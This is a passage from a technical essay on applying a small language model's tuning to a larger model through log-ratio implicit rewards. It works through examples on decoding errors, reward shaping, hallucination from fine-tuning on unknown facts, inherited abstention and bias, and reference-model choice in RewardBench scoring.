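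The exponentiated soft value after A is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for the small base model and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 for the large one. After B it is 5.5 for both. Ideal tuning multiplies each first token's probability by its exponentiated soft value and divides by the total. The small tuned model therefore picks A with probability 1.9/(1.9 + 5.5) = 0.26, which is right for the small model because it is bad at algebra. The large model, tuned directly, picks A with probability 9.1/(9.1 + 5.5) = 0.62.

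| Choice | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Token by token | Large, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| B first | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.49 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Correct, after A | 0.10 | 0.53 | 5.26 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correct, after B | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Token-by-token use gets the second step exactly right, since nothing remains to be written after it. The whole error is in the first step, where the large model inherits the small model's reluctance to use algebra. The whole-response calculation does not have this problem:

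| Response | Large base | Small pair's ratio | Whole-response use | Token-by-token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.45 | 2.70 | 0.616 | 0.254 |
| A, wrong | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| B, correct | 0.25 | 2.70 | 0.342 | 0.676 |
| B, wrong | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 0.068 |

The ratio for a whole response is the product of its two token ratios. For a correct answer, this is 0.51 × 5.26 through approach A and 1.49 × 1.82 through approach B. Both products are about 2.70, so the small model's expectations about the two approaches cancel out. When the ratio is applied to whole responses, they start with A 62% of the time, the same as with direct tuning.

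Token-by-token use harms accuracy much less than it harms the choice of approach. It gives a correct answer 93.0% of the time, against 95.9% for the directly tuned large model, 81.1% for the small tuned model and 70.0% for the large base model. By Liu and colleagues' measure, it closes 89% of the gap between the large base model and the directly tuned one. Such a benchmark result would look like a success, and readers would have to examine the responses to see that the transplant was mostly avoiding the method it was best at.

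Heavier tuning does not fix the first step. If the exponentiated reward for a correct answer is 1,000 instead of 10, token-by-token use picks approach A 17% of the time, while ideal tuning picks it 64% of the time. This gap has little effect on final accuracy, because a reward that strong makes almost every answer correct in the second step, whichever approach was picked.

The second step can't always make up for the first. Suppose the large base model finishes correctly only 10% of the time after B, with everything else as before. Direct tuning would give 91% correct answers, but token-by-token use gives 65%, which is worse than the small tuned model alone. If the large base model finishes correctly only 1% of the time after B, token-by-token use gives 32%, less than the 46% the large base model would score with no reward. These cases are extreme, since a larger model is rarely so much worse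 than a small one at anything, but they show that adding an exactly optimal reward one token at a time can lower the score.

### Why different token rewards can agree on whole responses

The small pair and the directly tuned large pair assign different rewards to the same tokens but rank complete responses identically. The general explanation is potential-based reward shaping, from reinforcement learning (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*). Shaping means adding extra rewards along the way to help an agent learn, and it can easily go wrong. In an experiment quoted in Klassen's (2016) seminar slides of the same name, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the agent rode in circles around the starting point.

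The remedy is to choose a potential $\Phi(s)$, any function that assigns a number to each state, and to make the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ equal to $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. With no discount ($\gamma=1$), a loop back to the same state earns no extra reward in total, because the gains and losses cancel. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. They also prove that any other kind of extra reward may produce a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

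A token's log-ratio is a shaped reward in this sense. The original reward is zero until the response ends, and the potential is the soft value. In the example, the two correct responses receive these rewards, with $\beta=1$:

| Source of the token rewards | A | Correct, after A | Total | B | Correct, after B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, all at the end | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
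| Small pair's log-ratios | −0.67 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Large pair's log-ratios | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.31 | −0.28 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

In each row, the two responses have equal totals, and the totals differ between rows only by a per-prompt constant. The first token's value differs between rows, and even its sign differs between the small and large pairs. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to human preferences and show that shaping leaves the predicted preferences between complete responses unchanged. So comparing finished responses to the same prompt cannot identify the correct row, however much data is used.

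The theorem applies to an agent that counts all future rewards when it chooses an action, so its guarantee does not cover a decoder that looks only at the next token. Klassen points out a special case in which the potential is the optimal value function. The remaining value is then zero in every state, so later rewards cannot change which action is best. The small pair's log-ratios fit this case for the small base model, with soft values in place of ordinary ones, because the token ratios average to one under that model at every prefix.

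Under the large base model, the average ratio at the second step is 4.79 after A and 1 after B. The greedy decoder ignores these future rewards. Multiplying 0.257 by 4.79 and 0.743 by 1 gives 1.23 and 0.74, and dividing by their total brings the probability of A back to 62%. A large model trained on the sum of the small pair's token rewards would learn this correction by itself. The training objective in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* credits each token only with its immediate log-ratio, so it does not guarantee that the model will learn the correction.

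Some evidence suggests that ignoring later rewards does little harm, but it comes from a different setting, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities. *OPD+* (2026) cites an earlier report that counting future token rewards brought no improvement there, even though doing so is more correct mathematically. This result is expected when the reward is the log-ratio between teacher and student. A student that matches the teacher at every prefix also matches it over whole responses, so the greedy objective and the one that counts future rewards have the same optimum, provided the student can reach it. In a transplant the two optima differ, as the example shows.

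### What the corrections cost

Scoring several tokens at once can reduce the error. The decoder draws several candidate chunks from the large base model, computes the small pair's ratio for each whole chunk, and keeps one with probability proportional to its ratio. The soft values inside the chunk cancel, and only the one at its end remains. In the example, a chunk of two tokens covers the whole response, so the result is exact apart from sampling error. Weak-to-strong search, which appears later among the decoding experiments, scores chunks with a small pair in a similar way.

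In Rafailov and colleagues' (2024) formulation, the search problem for a fixed-length expansion ends in a value term for the state where the search stops. A chunk shorter than the response still needs that term, and the small pair still supplies the wrong one. Longer chunks postpone the problem but need more candidates. If the large base model writes a suitable chunk one time in a thousand, the decoder needs about a thousand candidates, on average, to find one.

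Searching harder for responses with a high implicit reward can also expose the reward's flaws. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones, on a 2.8-billion-parameter model tuned to summarise Reddit posts. Five beams raised the model's win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell. Because they searched using the tuned model's own probabilities, these results are only indirect evidence about adding a small model's reward to a larger model.

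Sequential Monte Carlo, a standard statistical technique, corrects the step-by-step normalisation more directly. Let $Z_t$ be the number by which the decoder divides at step $t$. Token-by-token use divides each response by the product of its own $Z_t$, so multiplying that product back in recovers the whole-response formula:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{whole}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{token}}(y\mid x)\prod_t Z_t(x,y_{<t}).$$

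In practice, one generates many responses in parallel, gives each a weight that grows or shrinks with its $Z_t$, and periodically resamples them by copying responses with high weights and dropping those with low weights. In the example, a response that begins with A gets a weight of 4.79 and one that begins with B gets 1. Out of 1,000 responses, about 257 begin with A before resampling and about 620 do afterward.

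The method becomes exact as the number of parallel responses grows, but more responses take more compute, because all three models have to run on each one. With only eight responses, there is a 9% chance that none begins with A, and resampling cannot introduce an approach that none of them uses. Long responses make this worse, because the normalisers reflect the large model's skill at algebra only once it is doing the algebra, perhaps hundreds of tokens after the choice. By then, earlier rounds of resampling may have removed every response that uses algebra.

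The remaining option is to estimate the large model's soft values. One could have the large base model finish each candidate prefix several times, score the finished responses with the small pair, and average the exponentials of the scores. Yuan and colleagues' figures for training a process reward model (a model that scores the steps of a solution) give an idea of the computation involved. With ten steps per solution and eight continuations from each step, labelling takes 80 generated responses per prompt. They estimate that collecting such data takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model on final outcomes alone.

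Cohen and colleagues propose a correction that needs far less computation. They use the base model's own responses to estimate one fixed number for each token in the vocabulary, then add these numbers to the model's logits at every step. This can equal the exact correction only if the differences in soft value between tokens are the same after every prefix. The error term in their guarantee grows with the square root of the response's length. In the example, A should get a higher score because the large model can solve this question by algebra, but a fixed number would raise A's score in every other context too.

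Other researchers train a reward model to score unfinished text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on preferences between complete responses may assign arbitrary rewards to partial ones. It proposes training on partial responses as well, giving each one the label of the full response it came from.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores a prefix by its best possible completion, and adds a second training loss to enforce this. The best completion doesn't depend on which model writes the rest, so the score reflects neither the small model's weakness nor the large model's strength. In the example, A and B can both lead to a correct answer, so they would score equally and the large model would choose A half the time, which is better than 26% but below 62%.

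### Testing sequence-trained log-ratios on prefixes

The argument so far assumes that the small tuned model is an exact optimum, so its token log-ratios are correct for that model and become wrong only when the base changes. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a separate problem, which is that ordinary training may not produce correct token log-ratios even for the model that was trained. Training on finished responses constrains only the sum of the log-ratios, so many ways of dividing that sum among the tokens fit the same outcomes. The paper calls the token-level credits "weakly identified" and suggests that they may reflect formatting habits that happen to correlate with success.

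This can be true even though Yuan and colleagues proved that the log-ratio of a prefix is exactly the soft value of the implicit reward. Their identity holds for whatever implicit reward the pair of models defines, averaged over every completion the reference model might write. Training labels cover only the responses in the dataset, so the implicit reward of the other completions can be wrong and still enter the average.

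Gao and colleagues compared three ways of training a log-ratio as a reward on mathematics problems. Two use complete responses, one with labels of correct or incorrect and the other with pairs of a better and a worse answer. The third, their own Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model, applies the final outcome as a label at every prefix, which trains the score to indicate how often a continuation from that point succeeds. They tested the models on finding the faulty step in a written solution and on choosing the best of several complete answers.

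| Base model and test | Outcome labels | Preference pairs | Label at every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, finding the faulty step (F1) | 25.4 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, choosing a complete answer (% correct) | 25.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, finding the faulty step (F1) | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, choosing a complete answer (% correct) | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

Prefix training helped much more with locating errors than with ranking finished answers, as one would expect if the sums were roughly right but wrongly divided among tokens. Two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, also gained more than six points on the step test. The advantage of prefix training was much larger for the Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters than for the one with 8 billion. This is encouraging for transplants because their reward comes from the smaller model.

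The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of prefixes. The written solutions in the step test are formatted differently from the training responses, and Gao and colleagues treat the test as a measure of how well each reward works despite the difference. Their method also divides the score by prefix length and adds a margin between successes and failures, so some of the gain may come from those two changes.

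The weakness also appeared in reinforcement learning in some cases. Training the 0.6-billion-parameter model with only a program that checks answers gave an average score of 14.5% over five mathematics benchmarks. Adding token rewards from the sequence-trained log-ratios lowered this to 13.3% with outcome labels and 14.0% with preference pairs, while the prefix-trained reward raised it to 16.3%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the reward from preference pairs raised the average slightly, from 33.5% to 34.3%.

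None of these experiments adds a small model's reward to a larger model, and prefix training would not by itself make a transplant exact. Gao and colleagues stress that a prefix's value depends on which model continues from it, so they keep updating the reward model during reinforcement learning. A prefix reward trained on the small model's responses would still rate algebra poorly in the example above. To correct that, developers would need responses from the large model and a way to score them, and generating those responses is much of the work a transplant is supposed to avoid.

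## How gaps in the small model's knowledge enter the reward

The small model's limitations can reach the large model when the reward is applied one token at a time. They can also affect the reward earlier, while the small model is being tuned, and scoring whole responses does not remove those effects.

### Why shared ignorance should subtract out

There is a good argument that gaps in the small model's knowledge should not enter the reward. Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so the small tuned model has roughly the same factual knowledge as the small base model. Subtracting one model's log-probabilities from the other's should then remove the gaps they share, as it did for the two cities in the Yo-Yo Ma example. Even a large error cancels if tuning leaves it unchanged. If both small models give the wrong city 50 times the probability of the right one, the log-ratio is the same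 for both cities and the reward favours neither.

Liu and colleagues have some evidence that tuning mostly leaves a model's factual knowledge unchanged. They compared the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its transplanted version and measured how much the transplanted version raised the probability of each token it chose. In arithmetic word problems, the average increase was 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right-hand side, where only one answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of often misleading questions, the words that gained most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". They take this as support for the view that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style.

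But one of the ten words on their list is "provide", which most often came from "I cannot provide". Whether a model should use that stock phrase can depend on what the model knows, even though the phrase looks like style. The cancellation argument covers only what tuning leaves unchanged. If tuning changes how the small model responds to a question because the model doesn't know the answer, that change remains in the log-ratio.

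### Training on facts the small model lacks

Supervised fine-tuning can cause such changes unintentionally, because example answers often contain facts that the base model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model of the time. Their questions came from the Wikidata database and were about things such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts and both greedy and random decoding, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

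The model learned the unknown facts slowly. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point where the model performed best, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of these facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. In a linear fit, accuracy would fall by 8.3 points if all the training examples were unknown facts that the model had learned, and rise by 7.3 points if they were all known facts.

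Much of the loss was on questions the model used to answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues trained one version only on unknown facts, then tested it on questions the base model had always answered correctly with greedy decoding. Its accuracy on these fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

An implicit reward would include these losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small base model gives the right answer to an unrelated question a probability of 0.90 and a wrong answer 0.10, and that tuning on facts it doesn't know changes these to 0.40 and 0.60. The log-ratio is then higher for the wrong answer, and adding it to a large base model divides the odds of the right answer by 13.5. If the large model gave the right answer a probability of 0.95 before, it would give it 0.58 afterwards. Tuning the large model directly on the same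 data would probably do less damage, because fewer of the facts would be new to it.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the smallest model on equal numbers of facts it knew and facts it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall. Training on ordinary instructions and answers did less harm. After 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, the model's accuracy was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below where it started.

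The two papers explain the losses differently, and the explanation matters for a transplant. Gekhman and colleagues saw harm even on kinds of question absent from the training data, and suggested that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers with no basis in its knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tested this idea with made-up facts. When the facts were about names that resembled real ones, forgetting grew with the number of facts. Even a million facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. A general habit of guessing should have formed in both cases, so they attribute the forgetting to interference between entities that the model represents in similar ways.

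If they are right, the reward contains many separate errors about particular people and places, and these depend on how the small model represents their names. The same training might damage different facts in the large model. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding by Sun and colleagues that after a model learns new facts, the names that served as answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. In a transplant, those names would have a positive reward where they don't belong.

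Most of the damage can be prevented. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points by adding a KL penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model, trained for one pass on known facts only. The model still learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. A small model tuned this way may give a cleaner reward, although Kaplan and colleagues did not compute one. The damage may also be minor in ordinary use. When Liu and colleagues applied a small model's tuning on trivia questions to a 70-billion-parameter model, the large model scored within half a point of what it achieved with direct tuning.

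Another remedy is to remove from the training answers whatever the base model doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did this for Qwen3-4B-Base with 3,468 opening exchanges from a public set of conversations. They split each answer into claims and questioned the base model about every claim that required knowledge. A second model then rewrote the answer without the claims that the base model could not consistently recall, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

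The tuned model was then asked for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims, up from 36.0% with ordinary training. Refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell by about half. This may be a reasonable trade for the small model, since nearly all the refusals were about people for whom the ordinary version had made things up. But the training answers reflect what a 4-billion-parameter model can recall. With a larger model, the same procedure would probably keep more claims and produce fewer refusals, so adding the small model's reward to the larger model could make it refuse too often.

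### Training the small model to say "I don't know"

Some developers deliberately train models to abstain when they don't know the answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a base model answer every training question once and checked its answers. In one version of their method, the training target was the correct answer if the model had got it right, and an expression of uncertainty, such as "It is not known", if it had not. Later work, such as *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), also counts a question as known if the initial model answers it correctly.

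The same question can therefore have opposite targets for two models. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and ParaRel, a set of short factual ones. These are the results for subjects that were not in the training data:

| Test | Model | Base model's accuracy (%) | Questions answered after tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA-3B | 25.4 | 2.4 |
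| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 31.1 | 13.0 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA-3B | 30.2 | 40.8 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-7B | 34.4 | 28.1 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-13B | 34.5 | 30.2 |

The two LLaMA models make the cleaner comparison because OpenLLaMA is a separate project's reproduction. On MMLU, the larger model answered 48% of the questions and the smaller one 13%, so on at least 35% of the questions the larger model answered and the smaller one abstained. On ParaRel, the two base models were about equally accurate, and their tuned versions answered similar shares of the questions. The mismatch is large where the larger model has more knowledge, which is also where a transplant could help most.

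An invented example shows what the transplant would do with such a question. The small base model usually gets it wrong, so its developers train it to abstain, but the large base model usually gets it right.

| Response | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
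| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Multiplying the large base model's probabilities by the ratios gives 0.400, 0.007 and 0.450. Dividing each product by their total of 0.857 gives the last column (the rounded figures add up to slightly more than one). The transplant abstains about 53% of the time on a question that the large base model answers correctly 80% of the time. The error from expected continuations does not affect these figures, because they are for complete responses with a single normaliser.

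The reward divides the odds of the right answer against "I don't know" by nine. This moves the large base model from 8 to 1 in favour of the right answer to 9 to 8 in favour of abstaining. A decoder that always picked the most probable response would abstain every time. If the developers had applied R-Tuning to the large model, it would most likely have answered correctly in the first step, and they would have trained it to answer.

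A common way of scoring abstention would hide this loss. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on only the questions a model answers. By that measure the transplant scores 98% and the large base model 89%, although the transplant answers only 47% of all questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues' results show the same effect within a single model. Half of their training facts were unknown to the model, and they replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. But it answered only 58.7% of the test questions, so the share of all test questions it answered correctly fell to 36%.

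The whole-response proof requires both models to share one reward function. R-Tuning doesn't provide one because its labels come from each model's own mistakes. A fixed reward would help less than expected. Suppose the reward is $2\beta$ for a right answer, $-2\beta$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the small model reached the exact optimum for this reward, the transplant would answer correctly 98% of the time and abstain the other 2%.

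To reach that optimum, the small model would have to favour the right answer over the wrong one, but it cannot distinguish them on a question outside its training data. Tuning can then change only how often it answers. Seven out of eight of its answers are wrong, so the average reward for answering is $-1.5\beta$, and the best policy available to it raises abstention from 20% to 53%. After a transplant, the large model would abstain 33% of the time. A large model tuned directly under the same restriction would abstain only 2% of the time, because eight out of nine of its answers are right. The small model's lack of knowledge therefore affects the transplant even when the reward function is the same for both models.

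Some refusals should transfer well from a small model to a large one. Zhang and colleagues also tested questions with false premises, such as why mice can catch cats. On one set, the tuned 7-billion-parameter model refused 97% of the questions and the 13-billion-parameter model refused 96%. No model should answer such questions, so a small model's refusal is also right for a large one.

Abstention training doesn't always work even for the model that receives it. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024), models trained with R-Tuning often did worse than the original model. Tuning for accuracy alone discourages abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning left Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with almost no abstentions on a question-answering benchmark. Transplanting that tuning would push the large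 model to answer when it ought to abstain, but tuning the large model directly for accuracy would probably do the same.

### Signs of extra abstention after a transplant

The abstention studies never add one model's reward to another model, so they support the mechanism but don't measure the size of its effect in a transplant. Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA results give a rough idea of the size, because they include scores for informativeness as well as truth, and a refusal to answer is not informative. At 70 billion parameters, 92.8% of the transplant's answers were informative, compared with 93.8% for the directly tuned model. At 13 billion, the figures were 91.4% and 93.0%. If the transplants abstained more often, the difference was probably only a point or two.

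This is a weak test of the problem because the small model was at little disadvantage. The 7-billion-parameter chat model gave answers that were both true and informative 81.3% of the time, slightly more often than the 70-billion-parameter chat model. A better test would use obscure questions that the large base model can answer and the small one cannot, and would count refusals separately from vague answers.

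Liu and colleagues also multiplied the log-ratio by a weight between 0.2 and 2. Answers became more truthful as the weight increased, but they were most informative at 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that too much tuning makes the model more likely to decline to answer. In the invented example, the transplant likewise abstains more as the weight rises, 26% of the time at 0.5, 53% at 1 and 91% at 2. Lowering the weight therefore reduces unwanted abstention, but it also weakens the rest of the reward.

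### Preferences inherited from pretraining

Pretraining also leaves models with preferences, and tuning may respond to these as it does to gaps in knowledge. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. They compared how the models ranked possible answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher.

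Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models, before and after instruction tuning. To compare two of them, they treated Llama as if it were a tuned version of Gemma. The log-ratio $\log\pi_{\mathrm{Llama}}-\log\pi_{\mathrm{Gemma}}$ is then the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw log-ratio was hard to use because very improbable tokens dominated it. If one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, yet neither model would ever write it. A word that goes from 0.3 to 0.6 has a log-ratio of only 0.69. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

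$$\text{score}(y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\pi_{\mathrm{Gemma}}(y)+\pi_{\mathrm{Llama}}(y)\right]\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{Llama}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{Gemma}}(y)}.$$

The junk token now scores about 0.000003 and the ordinary word 0.31. In a check on a Gemma model fine-tuned to favour ten words about authority, this score recovered the change better than the alternatives tried. A transplant uses the raw log-ratio and depends on the large base model to give junk tokens a low probability. That low probability does not make the ratios themselves reliable.

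When the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B were compared on the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token. A formatting mark scored lowest, and "Love" scored second lowest. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of the two families' instruction-tuned models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time.

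A transplant from a small Llama pair would not necessarily make another model favour freedom. Both small checkpoints start from the same pretraining, so subtraction removes any preference that tuning leaves unchanged. Llama and Gemma have no shared starting point, so the whole difference remains when they are compared. In a transplant, the concern is how the preference affects what tuning changes.

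Christian and colleagues' training experiments suggest that preference training can reduce differences between reward models built on different base models. They trained one reward model from Llama and one from Gemma, with identical settings and the same 77,000 or so human preferences. During training, the Gemma version's scores rose for words such as "choice", and the Llama version's rose for words such as "families". The gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In runs with other data, mitigating the gap took about 100,000 preferences or more.

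So the same data corrected the two models in partly opposite directions. If a small tuned model's log-ratio contains such a correction, a large base model without the original bias would receive an unnecessary correction. The bias can also enter through the scores if developers tune the small model with a reward model built on the same small base. They would then need to use that reward model for the large model too, or the two sizes would have different reward functions.

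Two sizes of one family probably have similar preferences, since developers tend to pretrain them on much the same data, but all 21 pairings cross families, so this is untested. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" grew with model size in both families, with one exception. Larger models may have stronger preferences, in which case a small model's correction would be too weak for them. The growth may also come from the weighting, because a model that puts more probability on its favourite word gets a higher score for the same log-ratio. The risk of mismatched preferences is clearer when the small pair and the large model come from different families, as when the byte-level method combines OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1.

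## Scoring tests that change or remove the reference model

A simple way to test an implicit reward is to take two finished responses to the same prompt, one known to be better, and see which gets the higher score. No model has to write anything. The reward ranks the pair correctly when

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y_{\mathrm{better}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{better}}\mid x)}>\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y_{\mathrm{worse}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{worse}}\mid x)},$$

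that is, when tuning multiplied the better response's probability by a larger factor. Neither $\beta$ nor the per-prompt constant affects the comparison. Researchers can then swap the reference model for another one, or leave it out, and see how the accuracy changes.

Most of the tuned models in these tests were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for learning from pairs of better and worse answers. The reference model has usually already had supervised fine-tuning, so the log-ratio covers only the last stage of training. Mitchell and colleagues compare a chat model with its base model, so their log-ratios cover every stage after pretraining.

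### Changing the base and changing the reference

A transplant changes the base model to which one adds the log-ratio. The scoring tests change the reference inside the log-ratio. Using the large base model in both places undoes the transplant:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{large}}(y\mid x)\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{large}}(y\mid x)}=\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}tuned}}(y\mid x).$$

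If the large base model is also used as the reference, its probabilities cancel, leaving exactly the small tuned model. The large model's knowledge affects the result only where the large base model and the reference disagree, and they disagree because the reference is small. A better-informed reference is therefore not necessarily an improvement.

In the example of Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, suppose the small base model now gives the year of birth a probability of 0.60, the right city 0.05 and the wrong city 0.35. Tuning lowers the year to 0.02 and raises the right city to about 0.12 and the wrong city to about 0.86, keeping the cities in the same 1 to 7 ratio. The large base model still gives the year 0.60, the right city 0.36 and the wrong city 0.04.

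| Reference inside the ratio | Reward for the right city minus reward for the wrong city | Probability of the right city after adding the reward to the large base |
|---|---|---|
| Small base | 0 | 0.88 |
| None | −1.95 | 0.49 |
| Large base | −4.14 | 0.12 |

Without the reference model, the calculation multiplies the small tuned model's probabilities by the large base model's, so the small model's mistaken preference stays in the result instead of cancelling out.

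The first reward produces the best transplant, but it would get no credit in a scoring test for choosing between the cities. If the small base model had instead favoured the right city, leaving out the reference would have improved the ranking, because the score would have included the small model's own knowledge. That knowledge adds less to a transplant, since the large base model usually has it already. The accuracy of a log-ratio on its own is therefore an imperfect guide to which reference a transplant should use.

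### Leaving the reference out

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, so guessing which is better would score 50%. Its Chat section contains ordinary requests, and Chat Hard contains trick questions and answers that look good but miss the point. Safety tests whether a reward scores refusals higher when requests are dangerous, and real answers higher when requests are harmless but sound dangerous. Reasoning compares correct mathematics and code with faulty versions.

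Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models with their reference, then ranked the same responses by the tuned model's log-probability alone. Every model's average over the four sections fell, by between 4.5 and 18.0 points. Averaging the changes over the 14 models gives a mean fall of 11.6 points, but the sections differ greatly:

| Section | Average change without the reference (points) | Range across models |
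|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 | −16.2 to +35.8 |
| Chat Hard | −20.8 | −30.7 to −9.7 |
| Safety | −28.3 | −48.7 to −9.8 |
| Reasoning | +3.2 | −1.6 to +13.7 |

The losses are largest on Safety, probably because a model learns when to refuse mainly from tuning, and the log-ratio isolates what tuning changed. In Reasoning, many pairs of programs differ by only one or two tokens, and a model pretrained on a lot of code probably already gives the correct version a higher probability. The log-ratio subtracts that knowledge, so ranking without the reference works as well or slightly better. This doesn't justify dropping the reference from a transplant, where the large base model supplies its own knowledge of code.

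Removing the reference also biases the score towards short responses, because every extra token lowers the log-probability. This probably doesn't explain most of the losses, since the better responses Lambert and colleagues chose were generally no longer than the worse ones. It may matter for the 250 Safety prompts where the better response is a real answer and the worse one is probably a brief refusal.

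The Chat average combines losses of 1.7 to 16.2 points for eleven models with gains of 25 to 36 points for three Qwen 1.5 chat models. With a reference, the Qwen models had scored 54–62% on Chat, where most of the others scored above 90%. Lambert and colleagues note that Qwen's developers did not clearly document which reference they used in training. A mismatched reference could explain the low scores, although the Qwen models did well on Chat Hard with the same reference.

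### Using the wrong reference

A mismatch can certainly do a lot of damage. When Lambert and colleagues deliberately used a similar but different base model as the reference, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The algebra shows why:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}}}.$$

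The last term contains every difference between the two reference models and does not depend on the tuning. Suppose the correct log-ratio is always 2 nats higher for the better response, and the extra term adds a normally distributed error to that gap. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 nats, accuracy falls to 84%. At 10 nats it is 58%, and at 20 nats 54%. Errors of this size are plausible for long responses because small differences per token add up, although some of the total cancels between two responses.

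The small reference in a transplant should therefore be the checkpoint from which tuning started, or at least an earlier checkpoint of the same model. But the result is not evidence against adding a correct log-ratio to a different large model, because the choice of large model does not affect the ratio.

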